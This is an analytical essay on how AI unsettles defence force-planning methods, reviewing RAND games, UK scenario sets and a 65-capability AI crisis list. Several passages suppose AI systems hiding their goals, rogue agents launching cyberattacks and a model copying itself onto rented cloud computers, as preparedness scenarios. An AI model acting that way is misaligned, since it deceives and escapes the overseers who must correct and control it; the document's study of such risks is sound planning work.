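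Leftwich and colleagues chose a qualitative test partly because sophisticated models covering technologies such as AI, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons might not exist. But the test would do without most of the thousands of model runs that distinguish robust decision making from a careful discussion of scenarios. Its advantage is speed, which the Pentagon's joint scenario process lacked.

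There is no public record that the Air Force ran the test or adopted robust decision making. It did keep working with RAND, and *Proposed Analytical Products for the Air Force Warfighting Integration Capability* describes how RAND helped the same office decide what analysis to produce. Air Force Futures' *AF/A5/7 Capability Development Guidebook, Volume 2C* (2023) still bases its procedure on capability-based assessments. The guidebook covers the documents that justify a requirement, so it is weak evidence of how leaders choose between whole forces. The Air Force may also have used the newer methods in classified work.

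Davis's 2012 review for RAND gives reasons to expect slow adoption, and the history of the joint scenario process supports them. Officials protect their own offices' programmes, and analysis teams may be attached to their large models and approved scenarios. Popper, who also helped to develop robust decision making, says that nobody wants to reopen a set of scenarios once the services have agreed on it.

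Popper adds that uncertainty tends to disappear as information moves up an organisation. Junior analysts know which of their sources are shaky, but senior leaders receive a summary. Davis wants leaders to require every proposal to include a hedge in case its assumptions are wrong. He thinks it isn't enough for analysts to list their assumptions, wait for the leader to accept them and then present the results.

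## Which assumptions of each method AI puts in doubt

Planners can apply Dewar's first step, listing what a plan assumes, to their planning methods. Planners who use scenarios assume that a few wars can bound what the force needs, that scenarios stay valid for longer than they take to write, and that leaders will use them. Capability-based planners assume that they can list a force's tasks without forecasting technology, that commanders can recombine units faster than threats change, and that analysts can measure performance in advance. AI puts all six assumptions in some doubt. The doubt about measuring performance is probably the most serious, because scenario-based planners need the same measurements.

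### Whether a few wars can bound the rest

In his 2002 RAND study, Davis called the bounding threat a trick that had worked because the Soviet Union was dangerous in so many ways at once. He compared threats along nine dimensions, including warning time, force size and how predictable the enemy would be. The Soviet Union had far larger and better forces, but terrorists were the worse threat on nearly every other dimension.

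AI could give poor enemies more ways to outperform rich ones. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the logic of the publicly released AI models on which those systems are built. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, goes further and argues that scarcity pushes adversaries towards choices that make them deadlier than well-funded Western procurement allows. His evidence includes strike data for the Lancet, a Russian drone that attacks by crashing into its target. If he is right, a war with a poorer enemy might demand faster countermeasures than a war with China, and a force built only for a war over Taiwan would lack them.

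The best defence of the bounding threat is that few countries may be able to afford powerful AI. If only the United States and perhaps China can, which Pruet and colleagues think possible, China will be the worst case on more dimensions than it is now, and a Taiwan scenario will bound other wars better than it does today. The argument is weaker if other countries can copy models, but a copied model gives an enemy only the model's capability. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend not only on technology but also on organisation, culture and doctrine, and an enemy can't get those by copying a model.

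### How long a scenario lasts

The Pentagon's detailed scenarios took one to two years to build and approve, and its own way of fighting changed in the meantime. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to help combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages. The article predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents, which take actions themselves, over the next few years. A scenario in which human staffs do all of this work would need a new concept of operations.

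Fitzsimmons's proposal for quick, unapproved scenarios is more attractive when the subject is AI, because assumptions about AI can go out of date while a scenario awaits approval. Suppose, to use invented odds, that each assumption has an even chance of going out of date within a year, and that a scenario contains three such assumptions, which fail independently. If the scenario takes 18 months to approve, there is about a 4% chance that all three still hold by then. If a small team writes a rough version in a month, the chance is about 84%.

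Most of a scenario ages much more slowly than its assumptions about software. In the island example, the fleet's crossing will probably still take about two days in 2035 whatever happens to AI, so planners could keep the geography and replace only those assumptions. AI may also speed up the writing of scenarios. In *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (RAND, 2026), William Marcellino, who directs the development of AI tools at RAND, mentions tools that help researchers design wargames. But drafting was only part of the delay, and such tools would not have settled the dispute between the Army and the Marines over who got the mission.

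A stronger defence of scenarios is that a scenario set in 2039 can get this year's AI wrong as long as its assumptions about 2039 are plausible. This is correct, and it is a reason to judge scenarios by the range of futures they cover. The defence is weaker for a point scenario, which makes a single set of assumptions about 2039 and so has only one chance of being right.

### Whether leaders will use it

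Pentagon leaders largely set aside their official scenarios in 2011, well before AI mattered to the decision, but AI makes scenarios harder to believe. A leader who can't tell which claims about AI are realistic may dismiss an accurate scenario as science fiction or accept an unrealistic one. Chinese officers worry about this too. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals linked to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and found that commanders' lack of AI literacy was a recurring concern.

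If AI makes scenarios easy to write, each service could also come to budget meetings with a polished scenario that favours its own forces. The services were already doing this in the 1990s, when scenarios took much longer to write.

Still, leaders find stories easier to follow than tables, so a scenario may be the best way to show them why a model that scores very well in tests could be little use at sea.

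### Listing tasks without forecasting the technology

Stopping an invasion was a sensible task for an army in 1950 and will probably be one in 2050. Narrower tasks depend more on technology. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the PLA is teaching its troops "counter-AI warfare". The troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that the enemy's AI misidentifies them, to feed false data into the enemy's systems, and to notice when their own machines are wrong.

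A planner in 2005 is unlikely to have listed "corrupt the data that the enemy's image-recognition software relies on" as a task, because the task makes sense only if the enemy uses such software. To list such tasks in time to prepare for them, planners have to forecast the technology after all.

Planners can instead word the tasks broadly. "Prevent the enemy from finding our forces" covers camouflage, decoys and corrupted data, and will remain valid for decades. But it does little to help an official choose between a cheap decoy and a stealthier aircraft.

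Capability-based planners can reply that they never needed a permanent list of tasks. Davis thinks leaders should set requirements after seeing the options, rather than deriving them automatically from intelligence forecasts. He also expects planners to use scenarios when drawing up the list, much as a helicopter designer who has heard about many possible uses will remember to protect the blades against desert dust. If planners add a task in 2027, they can keep most of the force they already have. This reply holds as long as somebody notices the new task soon enough to buy what it requires.

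### Recombining units in time

Davis's modular forces work only if commanders can recombine the parts before the enemy changes its methods. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), describes a contest in which this might be very difficult. SCSP expects a force that can improve its weapons and tactics overnight to crush one stuck in a procurement cycle lasting years.

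Suppose the enemy changes its drone tactics every eight weeks, and a commander needs six weeks to assemble a new mix of units and practise with it. The force then has the right mix for two weeks out of eight. If the commander cuts the six weeks to two, the force has the right mix for six weeks out of eight. But if the enemy starts changing tactics every four weeks and the commander still needs six, the force never has the right mix, however many useful units it has.

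AI could shorten the commander's side of this too. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that small, AI-assisted staffs can make decisions in minutes that used to take days. Planning is only part of the six weeks, however, and crews who have never worked together still have to practise. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, advises American forces to assume that they will have poor connections or none in most future operations. Units that need a shared network to communicate may then not be able to combine at all.

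The strongest reply is that software can change what a building block does. If a drone's abilities depend mostly on its software, a force can adapt by updating the drones it already has, without moving any units. This would favour modular forces, provided that the updates reach the front and work there. The force would also need a way to tell whether each update works.

### Measuring performance in advance

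Engineers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time. That is expensive for a missile, but the results remain useful for years because the design stays the same. If a developer updates a drone's software every month, the engineers need 300 new trials every month, unless they can show that the update didn't affect what they tested.

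The results of these trials also hold only for the conditions in which the engineers ran them, and AI's performance varies greatly across conditions and tasks. Marcellino says AI can be "both brilliant and stupid" and concludes that people will need to stay involved for a long time. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), the pilot Greg Search, who flight-tested uncrewed aircraft designed to fight alongside crewed fighters, writes that troubleshooting errors at high speed in the cockpit was not the hardest part of the work.

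Average scores hide this unevenness. Suppose a model recognises 95% of armoured vehicles in open country and 35% in woodland. If three-quarters of the tests take place in open country, its average score is 80%. An enemy who discovers the weakness will drive through the woods, and the useful figure is then 35%. Daniels recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, which would help. Companies with an interest in military AI, including Leidos and Primer AI, supported his report, but better testing does not obviously serve their interests.

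Planners can measure one system well and still not know how the whole force will perform. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an air and space power research institute, argues that the Pentagon has no framework for systematically judging force structure by cost per effect, meaning the price of a result in combat, so debates rely on the price of individual weapons. It proposes using simple models to explore the options and simulations of whole campaigns to check the results, much like Davis's family of models.

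Scenario-based planning has the same problems, since the planners in the island example also had to know each missile's chance of sinking a ship. Capability-based planners have an advantage because they can use the whole range from 35% to 95% in their analysis, while a point scenario allows only one figure. A scenario planner could reply that a real war is fought on particular terrain, and that someone who has studied the likely invasion route will know whether it goes through a wood.

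### AI on both sides of the halting problem

Davis's halting model shows which of AI's effects capability-based planners can handle. In its bad case, the attacking army stops only after losing 3,000 vehicles. The defenders' first 100 shooters each destroy four vehicles a day, but they can't attack for five days.

Suppose AI doubles the kills per shooter by recognising vehicles better, or cuts the time needed to suppress air defences to one day. The enemy can also use AI. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese military writers are interested in using it to speed up warehousing, supply and mobilisation. An enemy that mobilises faster gives less warning, so the defenders might have half as many shooters in place on the first day. The enemy could also build decoys that the defenders' software can't tell from real vehicles. The table shows the results, using invented sizes for all these effects.

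| Change to the bad case | Days until halt | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.1 | 635 km |
| Defenders' kills per shooter double | 7.2 | 502 km |
| Suppression takes one day | 6.2 | 436 km |
| Both improvements | 3.9 | 273 km |
| Kills per shooter double, but only 50 shooters are present on the first day | 7.9 | 556 km |
| Kills per shooter double, but three of every four targets are decoys | 12.3 | 864 km |

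Faster suppression shortens the army's advance by 199 km, and better recognition shortens it by 133 km. Together they shorten it by 362 km, which is 30 km more than the sum. When the attacks start earlier, fewer shooters have arrived, so destroying 3,000 vehicles takes longer and doubling the kill rate saves more time. Even so, the army advances almost three times as far as the 100 km goal allows.

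If the enemy's mobilisation halves the number of shooters on the first day, the defenders keep 79 km of the 133 km they gained from better recognition. With the decoys, only two of every eight attacks hit a real vehicle, and the army travels further than if neither side had improved. These changes are large, but planners can handle all of them by putting new values into an existing model.

They can't do that when AI adds a variable. The model assumes that kills per shooter stay the same throughout the war. Suppose instead that the enemy learns how the defenders' software recognises vehicles and changes its vehicles' appearance every night, using methods like those Singer and Graham describe. If the kill rate starts at eight and falls by a quarter each day, the army stops after about 539 km, only 37 km farther than with no learning. If the rate halves each day, the defenders destroy 1,328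 vehicles on their first day of attacks, 712 on the second and 380 on the third. The total never passes 2,848, which is too few to stop the army.

No choice of values in the original model gives that result unless the defenders destroy nothing, because more shooters arrive every day and will eventually stop any army. A planner could run tens of thousands of cases, as Davis and Carrillo did, without finding that result.

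AI could also remove the mission that planners are preparing for. If cheap AI-guided drones made any large column of vehicles easy to find and destroy, a sensible enemy would no longer send 3,000 vehicles down a road. It might send small groups on foot, or attack power stations until the government agreed to its terms. The planners' calculations about halting the column would still be right, but they would not apply to these attacks.

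Supporters of capability-based planning have good replies to both examples. An analyst can add a learning rate to a five-variable spreadsheet in an afternoon, while adding one to a detailed Pentagon scenario would take a new concept of operations and new data. The invasion may no longer be a threat only because the defending country can stop it, so giving up its anti-vehicle weapons might make an invasion possible again. This is a reason to keep enough of them to deter an invasion, but not to buy more.

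Someone still has to think of the missing variable, and scenarios are better at prompting this. For example, officers playing the enemy would ask on the second day of the war how to respond to the missiles that hit them on the first.

### RAND's four competitions

In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They ask how AI might change each competition, rather than starting from wars or tasks.

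The study considers what would happen if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* puts it in its account of the study. This is a demanding assumption about model capability, but it does not depend on when such AI arrives. The researchers also assume that some limits would remain. Even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. In their examples both sides usually have advanced AI, which is reasonable if Elbaum is right about copying.

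The study concludes that AI favours quantity over quality. It uses the Lanchester square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The factor of nine is the advantage that Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 propeller fighter in 1945. The researchers think this is probably about the largest advantage one side can achieve against a sophisticated enemy.

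Outnumbering an enemy three to one used to cost too much, but uncrewed aircraft could make it affordable because they don't need cockpits or pilot training, and a force can store them for years like missiles. The researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58. If the jets in the example cost as much as a J-20, the price of 300 of them would buy 1,410 robots, more than the 900 needed to match them. The robots would lose that advantage if their price rose by more than about 57%, which is a modest overrun for a new military aircraft.

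CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* finds that autonomous aircraft could be a cheaper alternative to crewed fighters, but it compares only purchase prices. It notes that development and sustainment, which its figures exclude, make up a large part of what the Pentagon spends on fighters. If forces can store robots like missiles, the savings are probably larger than the purchase prices suggest.

The choice of the square law matters more. It assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, so the larger side can concentrate its attacks. If the aircraft meet one at a time, strength depends on the number of units, not its square. The jets' strength is then 2,700, and they would beat 950 drones with more than 190 jets left. They would also beat 1,410 drones. The finding therefore depends on the cheap aircraft arriving together, which would be hard for short-range drones in the Pacific.

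In the competition between hiding and finding, the researchers think AI may thicken the fog of war. They describe "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy's sensors. A 2019 War on the Rocks article presented an early version of this idea. It suggested that an army could add signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic, so that an enemy would have few real examples from which to learn to tell genuine traffic from fake.

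The study's mathematical argument is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to solve every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because planning delivery routes is also NP-hard and delivery companies' software still finds good routes. But an opposing army with enough decoys would be trying to make the problem harder, unlike a delivery company's customers.

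Other observers disagree about which side AI favours. SCSP thinks the battlefield is becoming transparent, which helps the defender but also makes a first strike more tempting. Officials quoted in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) think the information environment is already much less transparent than it was and that AI will make it worse. They may be talking about different things, since drones could make tanks easier to find while fake videos make a government's intentions harder to know. Planners deciding on ballistic-missile submarines need to know whether AI can find a submarine, and neither general claim settles that.

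The researchers expect mission command, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to achieve them, to survive rather than give way to a single AI general or independent swarms. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, and AI makes both cleverer without giving either the other's information. This argument depends on poor communications, because a headquarters that could see everything its units saw would have less reason to delegate.

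The same argument is going on in China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, find that some PLA researchers want to give lower-level commanders more authority because they expect new technology and large amounts of data to overload the people at the top. American planners therefore can't assume that the PLA will remain more centralised than American forces.

The study's outlook for cyber defence is more optimistic. Attackers need to find only one flaw in a network, while defenders have to protect all of it. If AI helps programmers write code with far fewer flaws, attackers will have less to find. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws and attackers have a 1% chance of finding each one in a given month. They are almost certain to get in that month. With 100 flaws their chance is still 63%, and with 10 it is about 10%. Defenders therefore get most of the benefit only after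 removing nearly all of the flaws.

Attackers have AI too, and if it raises their chance of finding each flaw to 5%, they get into a network with 10 flaws about 40% of the time. They can also get in through the AI that guards the network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides but does not try to settle whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

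Burdette and colleagues conclude that American forces should look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". They call their work a preliminary assessment, meant to set the terms for a more systematic debate, and suggest only that the armed forces "might" need to change important parts of how they operate. ScienceBlog states the case much more firmly, reporting that militaries which simply add AI to their existing approach will lose to those willing to rethink it, and that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". The cheaper swarm does win every time in the square law, because that model is deterministic.

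### Whether competitions are a better starting point

Armies have always tried to hide from each other and will probably still do so in 2039. The four competitions, which include hiding versus finding, are therefore more durable than a scenario about a particular island or a task such as halting a column of tanks. If drones end armoured invasions, the planners' halting model will be of little use, but the small groups that replace the column will still need to hide and the defenders will still need to find them.

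The conclusions about who wins each competition are much less durable. RAND and SCSP published nearly opposite views on hiding less than a year apart. A planner who buys thousands of decoys in the belief that AI favours hiding is relying on a forecast about technology, which may be bolder than any in a typical scenario.

The list may also be incomplete. NDU Press (2026) describes an "analytic competition" in which each side races to use data analysis in its operations and to degrade the other's. SCSP and Ruzic give most weight to how fast a force adapts. A planner could add either or both to the four competitions on the list, and there is no obvious rule for when to stop.

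Planners also can't tell from a competition how much to buy. A government that knows AI favours quantity still doesn't know whether it needs 900 drones or 9,000, or whether they can reach the battle. A scenario planner can answer those questions because a scenario specifies distances. A capability-based planner would add that finding the enemy is only a means to an end, since a force could win the competition to find ships and still fail to stop them from landing.

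The four competitions are more useful as a list of things to vary. If each can go either way, there are 16 combinations, few enough for a committee to discuss. Planners could ask which of the 16 would defeat the force of 18 bombers in the island invasion. If cheap decoys hide the transports, the bombers may fire all 375 missiles and sink too few ships. If cyberattacks delay the order to take off, the bombers could arrive late even with ten days' warning. Planners could then do the same for the blockade, where the bombers would have little to do in any of the 16.

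## Scenario sets and capability lists written for AI

Planners who start from the four competitions would have to turn the 16 combinations into scenarios themselves. Governments and research institutes have already written much more detailed AI scenarios, and one team has listed the capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis. Most of this work is for civilian officials, so a defence ministry that uses it needs to know what is missing.

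### Five worlds for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios for 2030. The office, which advises the British government, wants every department to test its policies against the same five.

| World | AI compared with people | International setting | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of mental tasks | The US lead over China is narrow | Defences mostly keep pace with attacks |
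| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of mental tasks | Many countries compete at the frontier | Attacks mostly outpace defences |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most mental tasks | Allies share safety standards | Systems are mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most mental tasks | Britain depends more on the United States | Systems are generally safe |
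| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | The United States leads an arms race, with China close behind | AI systems hide their goals and control critical systems |

The method dates from 2023, when the office picked five factors that were both important and very uncertain, such as how fast AI would improve. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

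For the 2026 set, the office rewrote the evidence, split job losses from adoption to make a sixth factor, and scored each world from 1 to 5 on every factor. Slow Burn, for example, gets 1 for capability, 1 for adoption and 4 for security. Six factors with five settings each allow 15,625 combinations. Many would be absurd, but five worlds still cover very little of that range.

The office leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. It also gives no probabilities, but readers may infer some because two of the worlds have slow progress, two have steady progress and one has fast progress.

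The number of worlds the office wrote at each speed of progress can change how forces rank, as the three invented forces from the earlier regret table show. If planners score each force in the five worlds by speed of progress alone and average the results, the mixed force gets 64, the crewed-heavy force 58 and the autonomous-heavy force 56. If they count each speed once, the mixed force gets 65, the autonomous-heavy force 62 and the crewed-heavy force 52. The mixed force scores highest both times, but the other two change places.

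Planners who varied only the speed of AI progress would miss the effect of how many countries have advanced AI. The crewed-heavy force did well under slow progress, which describes both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. But in Open Frontier many countries have models close to the best, so crewed aircraft might meet large numbers of capable drones sent by fairly poor enemies. Preparing for a war with China is also less likely to cover the demands of other wars in that world than in Take-Off, where only the United States and China are near the front.

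The set assumes that countries go on building military AI at both ends of the office's scale for global cooperation. This is reasonable, but it leaves defence planners without a scenario in which arms control works. The military detail is also thin. In Slow Burn, AI is central to drone warfare and people still approve most of its uses, but planners need more than that to size a force.

A more serious gap is that in these worlds, more capable AI generally leads to more adoption. The office concedes that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but none of the five worlds has both. A defence ministry would particularly want to test that combination, given Danzig's warning about militaries that cannot assimilate AI.

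The scenarios also cover too short a period for defence planning. Each ends in 2030, with a few points on the years to 2040, when the office says outcomes become significantly more uncertain. A major American weapon that enters development now would reach its first units in about 2039, so some of the most useful material for defence planners is in these short outlooks to 2040. In the one for Slow Burn, China could overtake the United States, and a later breakthrough could catch institutions off guard after years of slow progress.

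### Rehearsing a crisis

A set of scenarios does not show what officials would do in each one. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, argued that the US government should work out in advance what it would do if it lost control of an AI system or if China pulled ahead.

RAND, where Mitre works, rehearses such events in "Day After" games. It had used the format to study nuclear proliferation before *Strategic Information Warfare* applied it in the 1990s to attacks on information systems. In that scenario, the United States and its allies were at war with Iran at the turn of the century. RAND ran the game six times in five months.

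In the AI version, the players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and recommend a response to a development in AI. RAND describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the path to a transformed world. These signposts are invented, unlike those in assumption-based planning, and RAND leaves the players to decide what should follow from them.

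*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario. The players often disagreed about things it had not settled, and their advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Scenario writers can specify the enemy and the crisis and still leave open the assumptions that determine the players' advice.

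*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from ten games with 119 players. In the scenario, a virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI transforms biological weapons or only makes them somewhat easier to develop, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them. Players rated better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build.

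*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) identifies three capabilities that governments should build before a crisis, based on four runs of another game, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Girven, a RAND researcher, promised in October 2025 to publish results from further scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, and to combine the lessons from all of them.

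The largest group of games in these reports deals with economic and societal impacts rather than security in the usual sense. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, the players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could cope with. RAND's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has.

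The games are decent evidence that the government lacks a suitable tool, because experienced officials looked for one and couldn't find it. They are not evidence that the disruption will happen, because RAND wrote it into the scenario. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises AI companies and the press for confusing the two. Lawson argues that the media treat a scenario as evidence of a threat merely because serious people are worried enough to rehearse it, and that American cyber policy has followed this pattern for thirty years. A ministry would make the same mistake if it cited the 26 games as 26 warnings that the disruption is coming.

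RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total number of RAND games in the hundreds, while the four American reports above describe 46.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one game each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer releases an equally capable model with few safety limits, which anyone can download and run. Restricting FlowGPT no longer stops the attacks, so the government loses whatever influence it had.

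Players had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. They also spent time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis, and afterwards asked for escalation thresholds that governments would agree on in advance. A defence ministry would also have to rely on the developer's account if only the developer could observe a signpost for AI.

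CIGI, a research institute, ran a scenario exercise with the Canadian government in spring 2025. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments immediately address the most challenging scenarios, as a way to deal with having too many. This is close to planning against a bounding threat, which is hard to do when one scenario needs vaccines and another needs secure computers.

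The most military of these exercises, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, took place in July 2026. Members of Congress played the United States in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. In the scenario, American intelligence detected preparations for a cyberattack as Chinese forces in effect quarantined the island.

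An opponent that reacts is an improvement on a fixed scenario, and an AI agent can play repeatedly without a team of specialists. But the agent learned from past operations, so it may poorly predict how China would use AI that China does not have yet.

### Ranking the issues for a defence ministry

In March 2024, the British Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office asked RAND for a short study of the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. Most earlier research had dealt with the battlefield or with civilian subjects such as AI safety. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) ranked issues and identified some that demanded urgent action, but it did not include scenarios or a list of forces.

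They count deep uncertainty about AI's effects among their most important findings. They think an initial ranking of issues is possible but want officials to revise it as the evidence improves. They say whether an issue becomes a risk or an opportunity depends on how quickly and effectively states adapt. This makes the ranking hard to use when deciding which forces to buy, since an issue could belong near the top for an army that adapts slowly and near the bottom for one that adapts fast.

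The Government Office for Science, citing METR, reports that the best models could complete software tasks of about four minutes with 50% success in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours by February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, although it covers only one kind of work. A ranking from 2024 should carry little weight in 2026 unless someone has redone it.

RAND planned follow-on work to help shape Britain's international engagement on military AI, which concerns diplomacy more than procurement. American work on unconventional weapons has also stopped short of procurement. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) drew on five workshops about how AI changes these threats to set out a research agenda for the Pentagon, and left the question of equipment for later.

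### A list of 65 capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) go furthest in applying capability-based planning to AI, though for civilian government. They argue that the method drives preparedness in defence and homeland security but that nobody has yet applied it seriously to AI. The five of them did the work as a small project in a summer programme run by Arcadia Impact, and they present it as a pilot.

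They object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as they could with COVID-19. The assessment behind the register also excludes new risks more than two years away, and any that officials think have less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year.

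In their view, it is much easier to work out what a government would need to do in a crisis than to compare the odds of different crises. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down, without agreeing on how likely this is.

Mengesha and colleagues built their scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class they chose three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations per class and 32 in all. The cyber questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have the technology, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves each step.

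The library has 28 scenarios, although one of the paper's charts shows 29. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers kept the most severe.

Each capability is a function paired with a target, such as containing (function) an AI system already in use (target), or containing the computing power it runs on. The list has 65 of these pairs. For every scenario, a rater judges each capability on five criteria:

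- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, or without measures that depend on it?
- Effectiveness, from 1 (no better than doing nothing) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis)
- Externalities, from 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (does lasting harm, or harms people who faced little of the risk)

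The first three are yes-or-no gates. Raters write down their reasons before they score, and they judge each capability as of the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know to use it and could make it work. The scales are coarse because the researchers preferred a reliable ranking to precise scores from a few people.

These pairs are incomplete by the standard of Taliaferro and colleagues, whose definition includes a level of performance. "Contain the computing power" could mean within an hour or within a month, and a government would need very different powers for each. The effectiveness score partly makes up for this, but only if raters assume the same speed.

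### Five rules for choosing

Nobody can afford all 65 capabilities, so the researchers wrote five rules for choosing among them. Each rule measures the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a test.

| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
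| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly, has no substitute, and the scenario threatens human survival |

"No-regret" here means only that the capability is useful and unlikely to backfire. It has little to do with Savage's regret, since nobody compares the capability with the best alternative.

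Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top on most of the rules. The researchers suggest that if this holds up in a full study, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. Choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis, for example, would cost little.

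The rules overlap, so their agreement means less than it seems to. A scenario that counts under Decisive-only or Do-no-harm must also count under No-regret, and one that counts under Worst-case must also count under Load-bearing. Four of the five rules also accept a capability that helps only partly. Decisive-only does not, and it gives a different answer. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passes in 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one), while containing AI systems already in use passes in 32% (about nine).

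Whether the rules agree therefore depends largely on whether partial help is enough. Partial help is often enough when a government is coordinating its response to a crisis, but sometimes not when it is trying to stop a runaway AI system.

### What the pilot can and cannot support

In some of the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government lacking any one of them would fail. Far fewer were indispensable in biological scenarios. The gap between what a scenario required and what a competent government could improvise was also wider for loss of control (62%) than for cyber threats (36%).

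If a response needs all 12 of its capabilities to work, improving only one of them helps very little. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response succeeds about 28% of the time. Raising one capability to 99% increases that to 31%, while raising all 12 to 99% increases it to 89%. Planners who rate each capability separately can't see this, and a government that builds half the list may get almost nothing for its money.

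But the figure of 12 out of 13 is a small team's judgement about situations no government has faced. The researchers admit that where the state has never acted, the ratings are informed guesses that reflect what the raters already believed. Each case has at most two ratings, too few to show much about how far experts would differ. The researchers' definition of "necessary" also raises the number, because it counts capabilities that matter only because other measures depend on them.

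A full study is feasible. Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios takes 1,820 judgements. If three experts each made all the judgements, at 15 minutes per judgement, they would need 1,365 hours in total, or about eight months of one person's work. The Pentagon spent longer than that on a single detailed scenario. Mengesha and colleagues also tried using a language model as a rater, but they want to check such ratings against experts' before relying on them.

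More ratings would not correct a biased scenario library. The researchers give every scenario the same weight and acknowledge that this is not neutral, because the results then depend on which scenarios were chosen. Seven of the 28 threaten human survival, so a simple count treats such catastrophes as a quarter of all futures. Unequal weights would bring back the predictions the method is meant to avoid. Officials could instead compare the results under several weightings, as Davis proposed for his scorecard, since recalculating them takes almost no time once the ratings exist.

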